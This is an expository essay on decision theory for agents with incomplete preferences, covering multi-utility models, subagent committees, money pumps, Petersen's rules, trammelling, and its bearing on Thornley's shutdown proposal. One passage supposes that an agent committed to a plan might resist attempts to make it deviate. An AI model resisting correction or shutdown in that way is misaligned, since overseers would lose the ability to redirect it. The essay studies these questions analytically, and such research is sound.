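An agent may know exactly what it values and still lack a preference because it has no precise probabilities. Truman Bewley's 1986 model represents such an agent with one utility function and a set of probability functions. The agent prefers one act to another if and only if the first has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. Evren calls this kind of incompleteness "indecisiveness in beliefs", as opposed to indecisiveness in tastes.

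An example is the participant in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment who can only place Urn B's chance of winning €15 between 33 and 47 per cent. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the bet on Urn B is worth between €4.95 and €7.05 to her. She prefers a sure €8 to the bet and the bet to a sure €4, but has no preference between the bet and a sure €6.

Gaps in beliefs and gaps in values affect different comparisons. An agent with Bewley's preferences can rank any two prizes it is certain to get, because it has only one utility function. An agent with several utility functions and a single probability function may be unable to rank two certain prizes. But it can rank any two bets that pay the same prize if every utility function assigns the prize more utility than getting nothing, because the bet more likely to pay is then better under all of them.

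Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, allow both kinds of gap at once. They represent the agent by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a utility function, and the agent prefers one option to another when every pair ranks it higher. Their options are "horse lotteries", which assign a lottery to each state of the world. One example gives an even chance of $10 or $20 if the Republicans win the next presidential election, and otherwise a 25 per cent chance of $5 and a 75 per cent chance of $10.

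Seidenfeld and colleagues keep Independence and require strict preference to be transitive, but they replace the usual continuity axiom with a condition on limits of sequences. The usual axiom would exclude some preferences that a set of utility functions can easily represent. For example, a traveller might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but be unable to compare Bangkok with any lottery between the other two, however favourable the odds. Her preferences can be represented by utility functions that all put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, with Bangkok taking every value in between. The usual axiom excludes her because it requires some lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff that she finds better than Bangkok and another that she finds worse. The utility functions of Seidenfeld and colleagues are also only nearly independent of the state, meaning that, with high probability,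 the value of a lottery varies only slightly from state to state.

Combining the two kinds of gap can rule out any compromise between two agents. Suppose two business partners have different beliefs and different values but agree that one prize is better than another. Seidenfeld and colleagues showed in 1989 that the only probability–utility pairs that respect all the strict preferences the partners share are the partners' own two pairs.

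Suppose, for example, that one partner thinks rain is 80 per cent likely and the other thinks it is 20 per cent likely. A compromise that respects their shared preferences has to rank acts by a weighted sum of their expected utilities. With equal weights, a prize that arrives in the rain counts for

0.8 × (first partner's utility) + 0.2 × (second partner's utility).

If it stays dry, the factors are reversed. Under the compromise, a prize's worth would depend mostly on one partner's values in the rain and mostly on the other's in dry weather, and no single utility function for prizes can represent this. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the balance between the partners would still change with the weather. A modeller can therefore freely add averages to a set of utility functions, but not to a set of probability–utility pairs.

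### A committee whose members can each block a change

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, interprets the set of utility functions as a committee. His example is an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to a plain one, and prefers both toppings to either alone. It won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. A committee of two would behave the same way if one member wanted pepperoni, the other wanted mushrooms, and each could veto any change it thought made the pizza worse.

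We can find a committee for a given agent by drawing an arrow from each option to every option the agent prefers to it. If there are finitely many options and the arrows never form a cycle, we can place the options in a space of several dimensions so that an arrow runs from X to Y exactly when Y is higher on every dimension. Each dimension is one member's utility. The smallest number of dimensions that works is called the order dimension, which is two for the pizza example.

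Wentworth contrasts this with a "weak" utility function, which lists the options in a single line so that every arrow points forward. This is an ordinal version of Aumann's function. The list can put pepperoni before or after mushrooms. Either order makes it look as if the committee has a hidden preference that the modeller has not discovered, when in fact the committee is only disposed to keep what it has.

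Markets are his main real-world example. Past trades change each trader's wealth, so a market's later behaviour can depend on how it reached its current prices. The traders never spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves, so the market has no preference between distributions.

The committee model claims that unanimity among a set of utility functions can describe an agent's preferences, and that the agent keeps what it has when the committee's members disagree. The multi-utility theorem supports only the first claim. A committee that tossed a coin whenever its members disagreed would have the same utility functions but would not always keep what it had. The theorem also does not show that the members are real parts of the agent, because adding a weighted average of existing members would not change the committee's preferences. Wentworth suggests that human behaviour approximates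 the choices of a committee of utility maximisers, but a good fit to people's choices would not be enough to show that people contain negotiating subagents.

His argument concerns options without uncertainty, and he left extending it to uncertain outcomes as an open problem. For lotteries with known probabilities, the multi-utility theorem provides a committee, but it assumes Independence rather than deriving it from the agent's avoidance of losses. Danan and colleagues allow each member to have incomplete preferences too. They assume that the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does. Under a technical condition, each of the group's utility functions is then a weighted sum of one function from each member's set, with nonnegative weights. The group may be more decisive than its members if it settles on one function for each member and one list of weights,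 or less decisive if it requires unanimity.

### Choosing from a menu

Suppose the agent has to choose one of A, A+, B and C, where C scores (5, 5). It prefers A+ to A and has no other preferences among the four, so no option is at least as good as all the others. The agent therefore can't simply choose the best option and needs another rule. The table compares five rules.

| Rule | Choice from A, A+, B and C | What the rule needs besides the preferences |
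|---|---|---|
| Choose any maximal option | A+, B or C | Nothing |
| Choose what is best under some weighting of the two functions | A+ or B | Nothing |
| Keep the status quo unless something is preferred | A+ if the agent holds A; otherwise whatever it holds | The agent's current holding |
| Randomise over the maximal options | A+, B or C, each with a fixed chance | The chances |
| Take the maximal option whose lower score is highest | C | Comparable scales |

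An option is maximal if the agent prefers no other available option to it. The rule that an agent must choose a maximal option excludes only A. Bales, Cohen and Handfield find it very plausible, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, that rationality requires at least this much when the agent knows the outcome of each option.

The weighting rule also excludes C. If w is the weight on the first score, then A+ is worth 3 + 8w, B is worth 9 − 6w, and C is always worth 5. B is better than A+ when w is below 3/7, and A+ is better when w is above it. At 3/7 they tie at about 6.4, and at any other weight the better of the two is worth more than that. C is therefore never best, even though the agent prefers neither A+ nor B to it.

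A coin toss shows what is wrong with C. An even lottery over A+ and B has the expected scores

((11 + 3)/2, (3 + 9)/2) = (7, 6),

so both functions put it above C. Any lottery with a chance of A+ between 1/4 and 2/3, and otherwise B, would also beat C. Evren shows that this holds generally for preferences that meet his conditions. If the agent can choose any lottery over the options on the menu, the maximal choices are exactly those that are best under some function in the set. The two rules differ only when lotteries are not available. The weighting rule then rejects an option if the agent would prefer some lottery over the others, even though nobody is offering one.

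Some philosophers and economists think the agent should not prefer the coin toss to C, because the toss will give it either A+ or B, and it prefers neither to C. Preferring the toss would therefore violate Negative Dominance, which conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence.

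Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, use a job offer to defend preferences of this kind. One contract pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The alternative is an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and holidays in proportion to their amounts has good reason to prefer the sure contract, since it is better on average on both. But she may not prefer it to either contract in the gamble. Negative Dominance would then require her to ignore an advantage in everything she cares about because it does not show up in her overall ranking of the final contracts.

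The multi-utility theorem assumes Independence, so an agent modelled with it prefers the coin toss to C. If the agent cannot toss a coin, the maximal rule permits it to choose C. This choice is consistent with the agent's preferences, because it prefers none of the available options to C.

The status quo rule, which the committee uses, makes the choice depend on history, since an agent that starts with B keeps B and an agent that starts with C keeps C. It also does not determine a choice if the agent starts with nothing and prefers all four options to having nothing. It can lead to losses over a series of offers, depending on how far ahead the agent plans.

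Randomising removes the dependence on history but can waste value. An agent that picks A+, B or C with equal probability has expected scores of about (6.3, 5.7). Tossing a coin between A+ and B would give it expected scores of (7, 6), which are better on both scales.

In many economic models, the agent first finds the maximal options and then applies a secondary criterion to choose among them. Evren mentions a 2011 model by Ok, Ortoleva and Riella in which an inferior option can affect this choice. On a menu of A, A+, B and C, where A is worse than A+ but not worse than B or C, the presence of A would make the agent more likely to choose A+. Cerreia-Vioglio (2016) also uses two preference relations for one decision maker, the first of which is a Bewley preference.

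A cautious agent might judge each option by its lower score. A+ and B then get 3 and C gets 5, so the agent chooses C, the one maximal option that the weighting rule excludes. But this choice depends on the zero point of each utility function, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every second score leaves the preferences unchanged, but the options become (11, 13), (3, 19) and (5, 15), and the agent chooses A+. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* avoids this problem by comparing amounts of money. For each utility function, there is a sure amount that is exactly as good as the lottery, and the agent values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. The weighting rule doesn't need this conversion because it considers every weight, so rescaling a function only changes which weight leads to which option.

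### Two opaque boxes

The rules for choosing from a menu of known prizes do not cover cases where the agent does not know which prize it will get. Hare (2010) devised such a case in *Take the sugar*, and decision theorists disagree about it. A coin toss determines which of two opaque boxes holds item A and which holds item B. The agent sees a dollar go into the right-hand box but does not know which item is in it. In the running example, the dollar turns A into A+ or B into B+, and B+ scores (4, 10).

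| | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left box | A (10, 2) | B (3, 9) | (6.5, 5.5) |
| Right box | B+ (4, 10) | A+ (11, 3) | (7.5, 6.5) |

However the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two prizes. Yet the right box has higher expected utility under both utility functions. Everyone agrees that the agent may take the right box, but they disagree about whether it must.

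Hare offered arguments on both sides. In favor of taking the right box, he argued that the agent knows of a reason to take it, the dollar, and knows of no reason to take the left one. He also compared the case with a simpler one in which a single opaque box contains A or B, and the agent can take it with or without an extra dollar. The agent should obviously take the dollar. The two cases offer the same chances of the same prizes, so if only these chances matter, the agent should take the right box too.

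On the other side, the agent knows that if it looked inside the boxes, it would have no preference between them, whatever they contain. It seems reasonable to defer to the judgement it would make with full information, so it seems free to take either box.

Hare leaned towards a theory he called prospectism, which permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility under some coherent way of completing the agent's preferences. This extends the weighting rule to gambles. Every completion ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, so the right box has the higher expected utility and the agent must take it.

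Bales and colleagues reject this conclusion. They call an action competitive if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Their criterion, Competitiveness, permits a rational agent to perform any competitive action, provided the choice does not affect the probabilities of the states. Without this restriction, someone who hears an air-raid siren could justify staying out of a shelter by reasoning that she will either die or survive, and that in both cases she would rather not sit in one. The left box is competitive, since its prize is no worse than the other box's whether the coin lands heads or tails. Competitiveness therefore permits the agent to take the left box, which prospectism forbids.

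They reply to the argument from the dollar with a case about a charity that gives clothes to someone whose house has burned down. One box contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and a coin toss decides which box gets which voucher. The right box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the casual voucher is in the left box and the charity has added a suit to each box. The recipient very strongly prefers the casual voucher with a suit to any outcome with the suit-shop voucher, so she should take the left box, which has a 50 per cent chance of this combination. But if she counted the items separately, she would wrongly choose the right box, because both boxes give her the same chances of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right one has the dollar. This is a good objection to Hare's argument from reasons, but it does not affect the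 calculation with two utility functions, because that calculation scores whole prizes.

Bales and colleagues also question the comparison with the single box. With the single box, the extra dollar gives the agent a better prize in every state, so it should take the dollar whatever the odds of A and B. With two boxes, the argument depends on the odds. Suppose the right box holds A+ only if a die lands on six, and otherwise holds B+. The left box then scores about (8.8, 3.2) and the right box about (5.2, 8.8), so prospectism permits either. Bales and colleagues say that prospectism requires the right box only when the odds are exactly even. That is true if there is no limit on how much better one item might be than the other. The two functions in the running example do set limits, and both give the right box a higher score as long as the chance that it holds A+ is between 3/7 and 4/7.

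Francis and Gustafsson defend the right box by arguing that a person cannot always adopt the attitude she knows she would have with full information. Suppose one ticket gives A+ if a coin lands heads and A if it lands tails, and another gives the reverse. Before the toss, she should be indifferent between the tickets, even though she knows she would not be if she knew how the coin had landed. Defenders of the left box therefore need to explain why she may adopt the lack of preference she would have with full information.

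They also explain where the right box's advantage comes from. Suppose the prizes are a career in law, which pays better, and a career in poetry, which is more fulfilling, and the right box adds a dollar to the salary. Both boxes give the same chance of a fulfilling career, but the expected salary is a dollar higher in the right one. The scores work the same way. Compared with the left box, the right box is 6 points worse on the first scale if the coin lands heads and 8 points better if it lands tails. On the second scale, it is 8 points better on heads and 6 points worse on tails. The right box is therefore one point better on average on each scale, so preferring it doesn't require trading one scale against the other.

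Their main argument starts from the claim that if one prize is at least as good as another in every way the agent cares about, the agent should not mind if the two prizes are swapped between equally likely states. An apple is better than poison in every way, and so is an orange. The argument then uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
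| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble turns into the next when poison and one of the fruits swap places. The third prize stays in the same state, so the agent can ignore that state by Savage's sure-thing principle. It should therefore be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and by Transitivity between the first and the last. Those two differ only in that the apple and the orange have swapped places. So the agent should not mind which of two equally likely states brings the apple and which brings the orange, even if it cannot rank the fruits.

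The same reasoning applies to A and B. The left box, with A on heads and B on tails, is exactly as good as a third box with B on heads and A on tails. The right box is better than this third box however the coin lands. By Transitivity, the agent should prefer the right box to the left.

A defender of Competitiveness can resist this argument only by giving up Transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the claim about swapping ranked prizes. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that any plausible theory must reject Transitivity if it says an agent should not disprefer an option that never does worse. *Hard Choices Made Harder* proves a wider impossibility result, that no decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a handful of plausible constraints.

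Bales and colleagues also propose a stronger criterion, on which the agent must choose a competitive action if some actions are competitive and others are not. A further problem with this criterion is that it can require cyclic choices. Francis and Gustafsson describe three gambles over three equally likely states. The first pays A+, B and A, the second pays A, A+ and B, and the third pays B, A and A+. In each pairwise choice, one gamble is better in one state and unranked against the other in the remaining two. The stronger criterion would require the agent to choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Both utility functions give all three gambles the same expected score. The weaker criterion avoids this problem because it permits choices without requiring them.

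The case for the right box is stronger because it relies on principles that most decision theorists accept for ranked prizes. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also recommends comparing gambles by their chances of better outcomes, even when some outcomes are not comparable. If a set of utility functions represents preferences over lotteries, those preferences satisfy Independence and Transitivity, which together imply that an even lottery over A+ and B+ is better than an even lottery over A and B. The left box is then not maximal, so both the maximal rule and the weighting rule exclude it. Keeping Competitiveness requires a different model, in which it matters which state brings which prize.

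### Predicting a set of choices

For an agent with complete preferences, a utility function predicts a single choice from each menu, apart from ties. A set of utility functions usually predicts that the choice will be one of several options. If the menu is A, A+, B and C, the maximal rule predicts only that the agent will not choose A. A choice of A+, B or C fits the model but does little to confirm it.

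Choices can also look less consistent than the preferences behind them. An agent that may take any maximal option could choose A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+ in three separate choices. This looks like a cycle, although the agent's preferences are transitive. Evren credits this point to Michael Mandler and notes that in Rigotti and Shannon's work on security markets, the range of possible choices leaves the equilibrium indeterminate.

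A modeller can still predict a single choice by adding to the model either what the agent currently holds or a secondary criterion. Giving each option a fixed chance instead predicts how often the agent will choose it. Each addition is an assumption that the preferences do not support, so it needs its own evidence. Without one, predictions weaken as the gaps in the preferences widen. If the utility functions in the set disagreed about every pair of options, any choice would fit the model.

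## Avoiding losses over a sequence of choices

An agent with preferential gaps can end up worse off after several choices even if no single choice goes against its preferences. Suppose it holds A+ and a trader offers B in exchange. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. If it makes both trades, it goes from A+ at (11, 3) to A at (10, 2), which is worse on both scales.

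An agent that accepts a swap only when it prefers the new option cannot lose anything this way, but it can miss a gain. Suppose it holds A and knows that it can swap A for B today and B for A+ tomorrow. It refuses B because it does not prefer B to A, so it keeps A when it could have had A+. If someone gave it B today, it would refuse A+ tomorrow because it does not prefer A+ to B either.

Both agents follow a dominated strategy, meaning a plan that leads to a result the agent prefers less than the result of another plan it could have followed. Both are myopic, because they judge each swap as if it were the only choice they would make. A capable agent would presumably look ahead. If the only way to avoid such losses were to rank every pair of options, we would expect capable agents to end up with complete preferences, whatever preferences they started with.

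### A money pump for agents that look ahead

A money pump is a sequence of offers that leads an agent to a dominated result through choices it finds acceptable. Gustafsson (2022) defends Completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* with pumps that work even if the agent knows every offer in advance. The agent's advance knowledge matters because someone who knew more than the agent could exploit it no matter how sensible its preferences were.

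His simplest pump uses the same options as the free swaps above. At the first choice, the agent keeps A+ or gives it up. If it gives it up, it then chooses between A and B. The agent might end up with A, but its preferences don't force it to, since it may take B instead. Gustafsson therefore calls the pump non-forcing and concedes that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the trader may only end up swapping B for A+. He uses it to derive a rule about the first choice, from four premises:

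- Unexploitability: it is irrational to make a series of choices that ends in paying for something the agent could have kept for free, if it knew the choices in advance.
- Rational Decomposition: if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Decision-Tree Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
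- Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact do later, although it may depend on what the agent expects to do.

Suppose the agent gives up A+ and then takes A. Unexploitability implies that this series of choices is irrational. If the agent's preferences are not at fault, one of the two choices must be. The mistake must be giving up A+, because by the time the agent chooses A over B, A+ is no longer available and the agent does not prefer B to A. Future-Choice Independence implies that giving up A+ would have been a mistake even if the agent had then taken B.

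Under the resulting rule of precaution, an agent should not give up an option if it might then rationally choose a worse version and could not get anything it prefers to the original. This protects the agent from the simple pump, but Gustafsson uses the rule to build a longer pump that forces a loss. One such pump has four choices and uses the options of the running example plus a further option, A−, that scores (9, 1).

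| Choice | The agent can take | Or it can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | go on to choice 2 |
| 2 | A− | go on to choice 3 |
| 3 | B+ | go on to choice 4 |
| 4 | B | take A+ |

The agent works backwards from the end. At choice 4 it may take either option, since it does not rank them. At choice 3, going on could leave it with B instead of B+, and it does not prefer A+ to B+, so precaution requires it to take B+. Choice 2 is therefore between A− and B+, which it does not rank. At choice 1, going on could leave it with A− instead of A, and it does not prefer B+ to A, so precaution requires it to take A. But it could have had A+, which it prefers to A, by going on each time. Gustafsson concludes that the preferences themselves are irrational.

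The pump depends on the rule of precaution, which has an odd consequence. Suppose the agent always breaks ties in favour of B, and knows this. Giving up A+ would then leave it with B, which is not worse than A+, but precaution still forbids the trade. Gustafsson replies that he makes no assumption about what the agent expects to do. He adds that a critic would have to deny Separability, because if the agent's tie-breaking rule made it irrational to take A at the second choice, what is rational there would depend on something other than the available options.

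### Completing preferences by contract

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a trader who tries to exploit the agent. Wentworth had earlier modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. He reports that Nate Soares persuaded him he had overlooked the members' ability to make agreements in advance.

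In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it to the one they have. Their utilities are as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If John gave up his veto on the first change and David gave up his on the second, they could get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. But the second change might happen more often than the first, and David would then lose more anchovy than he gains. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract, with the probabilities set so that anchovy comes up as often as it did before.

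They give no figures for the contract, but we can calculate some for an example. Suppose John and David start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The table shows how many of the 125 equally likely sequences of offers end with each topping. The figures in the last column are averages, because David gives up his veto with a probability of 7/9, while John always gives up his.

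| Final topping | Both keep their vetoes | Only John gives his up | Both give theirs up | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 13 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Anchovy | 21 | 28 | 19 | 21 |
| Pepperoni | 29 | 28 | 37 | 35 |
| Sausage | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |

The randomised contract turns 6 cases of mushroom into pepperoni and changes nothing else. Both men gain, however strongly David likes anchovy. If both gave up their vetoes, David would gain with the utilities above, but he would lose if he cared a lot about anchovy and barely preferred pepperoni to mushroom.

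Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. A+, A and B in the running example are such a trio. If a system has no such trio, its options fall into groups that it ranks completely, and a utility function can describe it. They infer that a system with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to commit itself to more complete ones until a utility function describes what it does.

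Wentworth and Lorell also list several weaknesses in the argument. John and David don't think ahead when they judge an offer, but they do when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the foresight might come from something else, such as a designer, evolution or the training of a neural network. If the two men did think ahead at every offer, they might accept mushroom because a vegetarian would probably give them sausage for it. A fixed contract might also then stop suiting them as the offers ran out. The two men must also have similar expectations about the offers, or there may be no probabilities that both find attractive.

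Wentworth and Lorell note that most economists think no single utility function can represent a typical market. If so, the argument implies that traders are passing up gains that a contract could secure. They present this as a business opportunity, since someone could charge a fee for arranging the contract. But if nobody has taken the opportunity, the reason could be that such contracts are hard to write and enforce. The incentive to complete a group's preferences may then often be too weak to have any effect.

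### Remembering what the agent turned down

Elliott Thornley, whose proposal for the shutdown problem relies on preferential gaps, argues that a simple rule is enough to block the money pumps. An agent should not choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has swapped A+ for B would then refuse to swap B for A, because it prefers A+ to A. Refusing does not go against its preferences, since it does not prefer A to B.

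This rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, turns down X, and then has to choose between Y and Z. The rule requires it to take Z, which would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z. Both later options would be worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down X.

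Thornley examined the "coherence theorems" that AI safety researchers have often cited and found none that proves an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms to a utility function and does not address losses. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses from bets, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete preferences.

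Money-pump arguments connect Completeness with losses, but they depend on premises that a critic can reject. Gustafsson also uses them to argue that rational agents must satisfy the axioms, while the AI safety argument depends on the claim that advanced artificial agents will satisfy them. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume Completeness, so if the pump for Completeness fails, the others do not apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

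As stated, Thornley's rule prevents losses but does not secure every gain. The agent that holds A and refuses B has turned down only B, which it does not prefer to A, so the rule lets it keep A and miss A+. To avoid missing A+, the agent has to compare whole plans.

### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a rule for comparing plans, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proves that it avoids both kinds of failure. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable given its present preferences and remaining options. It may then pick any of these except one whose result was worse than that of another such plan when the agent could still choose either.

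Suppose an agent starts with A+ and can swap it for B, and then B for A. Its plans can end in A+, B or A. The rule excludes plans that end in A, and the agent still excludes A after swapping A+ for B. An agent that starts with A and can reach A+ through B must also exclude A, so it has to swap A for B, after which it may keep B or swap it for A+. In the four-choice pump, the rule allows only plans that end in A+ or B+, so the agent never takes A at the start.

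"Strong" refers to a rule for single choices from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley thinks rationality does not require preferences to be transitive if they can be incomplete. It requires only Suzumura consistency, which rules out cycles of "at least as good as" that include a strict preference. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has no preference between X and Z. These preferences are Suzumura consistent but not transitive. If all three options are available, the ordinary maximal rule permits Z, because the agent prefers neither X nor Y to Z. Bradley's rule excludes Z because the agent is indifferent between Z and Y, and prefers X to Y. If preferences are transitive, the two rules permit the same choices.

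Petersen's theorems cover agents that have precise probabilities and fixed preferences, satisfy Suzumura consistency, and face a finite number of choices. Which losses such an agent can avoid depends on how it looks ahead.

| How the agent chooses | When it knows the outcome of each plan | When outcomes depend on chance |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each choice alone, with Bradley's rule | Its preferences never force it into a loss, but it may still lose | Not covered |
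| Picks an acceptable plan and reconsiders at each step, with Petersen's rule | Avoids every dominated plan | The same, if the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Predicts its own later choices and works backwards, with Petersen's rule | Avoids every dominated plan | The same, without the restriction |

Working backwards normally requires a single best option at each point, which an agent with gaps in its preferences may not have. Petersen's procedure therefore considers each option the agent might take at that point separately, works out what would be best earlier on if the agent took it, and then compares the results. Bradley's rule is not enough for this procedure, because it compares options only at each point and may let the agent follow a dominated plan.

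These results refute the claim that avoiding dominated strategies requires a utility function. Petersen thinks the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* fails because it assumes an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. An agent that plans with a different rule gets the gain without a contract. This is a fair reply to the general claim, but John and David's contract was also a plan made in advance. Whether it differs from the plan Petersen describes depends on what the agent does after planning.

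### Letting the past govern the present

The rules of Thornley and Petersen both violate Decision-Tree Separability, because what they permit an agent to choose depends on its history as well as its preferences and current options. For example, two agents might have the same preferences and face the same choice between A and B, but one gave up A+ earlier and the other never had it. Under either rule, the first agent must take B, while the second may take A.

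Gustafsson thinks this is the same kind of mistake as honouring a sunk cost. Once A+ is gone, the fact that the agent could have kept it changes nothing about A or B. An agent could still take the past into account by treating "A, when I could have kept A+" as a different and worse outcome than plain A. Gustafsson rejects this too, because if an agent could describe outcomes as finely as it liked, any series of choices would count as rational. He therefore allows a distinction between outcomes only where it is rational to care about it, and he thinks it is not rational to care about this one.

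Resolute choice gives the past more influence over present choices. A resolute agent makes a plan at the start and keeps to it, even when it would later prefer to do something else. Edward McClennen developed the idea in a 1990 book, and Petersen notes that it gives the easiest protection against losses, because the agent never carries out a plan that was dominated at the start. The usual objection is that it is hard to see why an agent should follow a plan when it now prefers another option and is free to take it.

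That objection is weaker against Petersen's rule, which never requires the agent to act against its present preferences. Past choices matter only when those preferences don't settle the decision. If the agent has to choose between A and B and prefers neither to the other, it needs some way to decide. Choosing B because it earlier gave up A+ is at least as good as tossing a coin, and unlike a coin toss, it guarantees that the agent won't end up with A.

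Gustafsson could answer that rationality doesn't require a tie-breaking habit, so an agent that took A would have done nothing wrong at that point. If so, the pump still works as an argument about what rationality permits. But it doesn't show that agents with gaps will lose, because an agent can follow the habit whether or not rationality requires it. A prediction about artificial agents depends on whether they have the habit, and a designer can build it in as long as the agent can remember its plan or the options it has turned down.

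### Trammelling

It is harder to tell whether an agent that follows such a rule still has gaps in its preferences in any useful sense. After enough choices, it may have so few permitted options left that it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this worry trammelling.

One of Petersen's examples shows how this could happen. The agent first chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both items. Suppose the pair's score is the sum of the two items' scores.

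| First item | Second item | Total scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | (21, 5) |
| A | B | (13, 11) |
| B+ | A+ | (15, 13) |
| B+ | B | (7, 19) |

The pair of A and B is worse on both scales than the pair of B+ and A+, so the agent must avoid it. If the agent takes A first, it must take A+ second, although it does not rank A+ against B. Someone who saw only the second choice would think the agent preferred A+ to B.

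Petersen replies that the agent has lost nothing it had at the start. Before its first choice, it was free to follow any of three acceptable plans. Its later actions only carry out the plan it chose. In another of Petersen's examples, a hungry and thirsty mule cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not mean that it preferred hay.

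Petersen also points out that no complete ranking reproduces all the choices an agent with gaps may make. For example, a ranking on which A+ and B tie requires the agent to take B+ over A+, but an agent with a gap may take either. The same is true of the pairs in the table. If w is the weight on the first score, the pair of A and A+ is best when w is above 4/7, the pair of B+ and B is best when w is below 3/7, and the mixed pair is best in between, so no single weight permits all three.

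Wentworth objected in a comment on Petersen's article that this reply "just frontloads all the trammelling" to the moment when the agent picks its plan. From then on, the agent acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, and might resist attempts to make it deviate. Wentworth cares about what the agent does, so it does not help that the agent could have picked another plan at the start if it now defends the one it has. Another commenter raised the case of the agent that holds A and can reach A+ through B. Petersen's rule makes this agent give up A for B every time, even though it has no preference between them.

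Both sides are right about the behaviour they describe. Each single run of choices in the table fits some complete ranking, so an observer who sees only one run cannot tell whether the agent has gaps in its preferences, but an observer who sees it pick different plans in different runs can. Which of these matters depends on what the gaps are for. Petersen's answer is relevant if the aim is an agent that has no reason, when it plans, to prefer one kind of outcome to another. The agent's permissions at the start are not enough if it must also let people switch it between those outcomes halfway through. Petersen agrees, and says that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements for this reason.

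For agents that cannot foresee all their later choices, Petersen concedes that some trammelling can occur and proves a limit on it. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can rank any two options in the same class but cannot rank options from different classes. Then the agent remains free to choose between at least as many options as there are classes. In the running example, A and A+ could form one class and B and B+ another, which leaves the agent free to choose between A+ and B+. The theorem applies only if no improvement to an option in one class would make the agent prefer it to an option in another. An option that scores (18, 10), for example, beats both A and B, so it would have to belong to both classes.

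### An offer to complete the agent's preferences

Jeremy Gillen has argued that an agent with gaps would accept an offer to complete its preferences. His example involves shutdown, but the same numbers work with A+, A and B. The agent has a 90 per cent chance of being lucky, and it will learn whether it is before it chooses. If it is lucky, it can take A+ or B, and otherwise it can take A or B. It ranks neither A+ nor A against B, so suppose it tosses a fair coin in each case. It then has a 45 per cent chance of A+, a 5 per cent chance of A and a 50 per cent chance of B.

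Now suppose that it can commit itself in advance. It could promise to take B whenever it is unlucky, and to take B about 44.4 per cent of the time when it is lucky. Its overall chance of B is

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.444) ≈ 0.5,

as before, but the other 50 per cent now goes entirely to A+. The commitment has turned a 5 per cent chance of A into a 5 per cent chance of A+. Expected scores rise from (6.95, 5.95) to (7, 6), so the agent prefers to commit, by its own incomplete preferences. Afterwards it acts like an agent with a complete ranking on which A+ and B tie and both beat A.

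This works like the pizza contract, with a single agent in place of John and David. The agent must assign probabilities to its own later choices, and it can accept the offer only if it can bind itself or change how it breaks ties.

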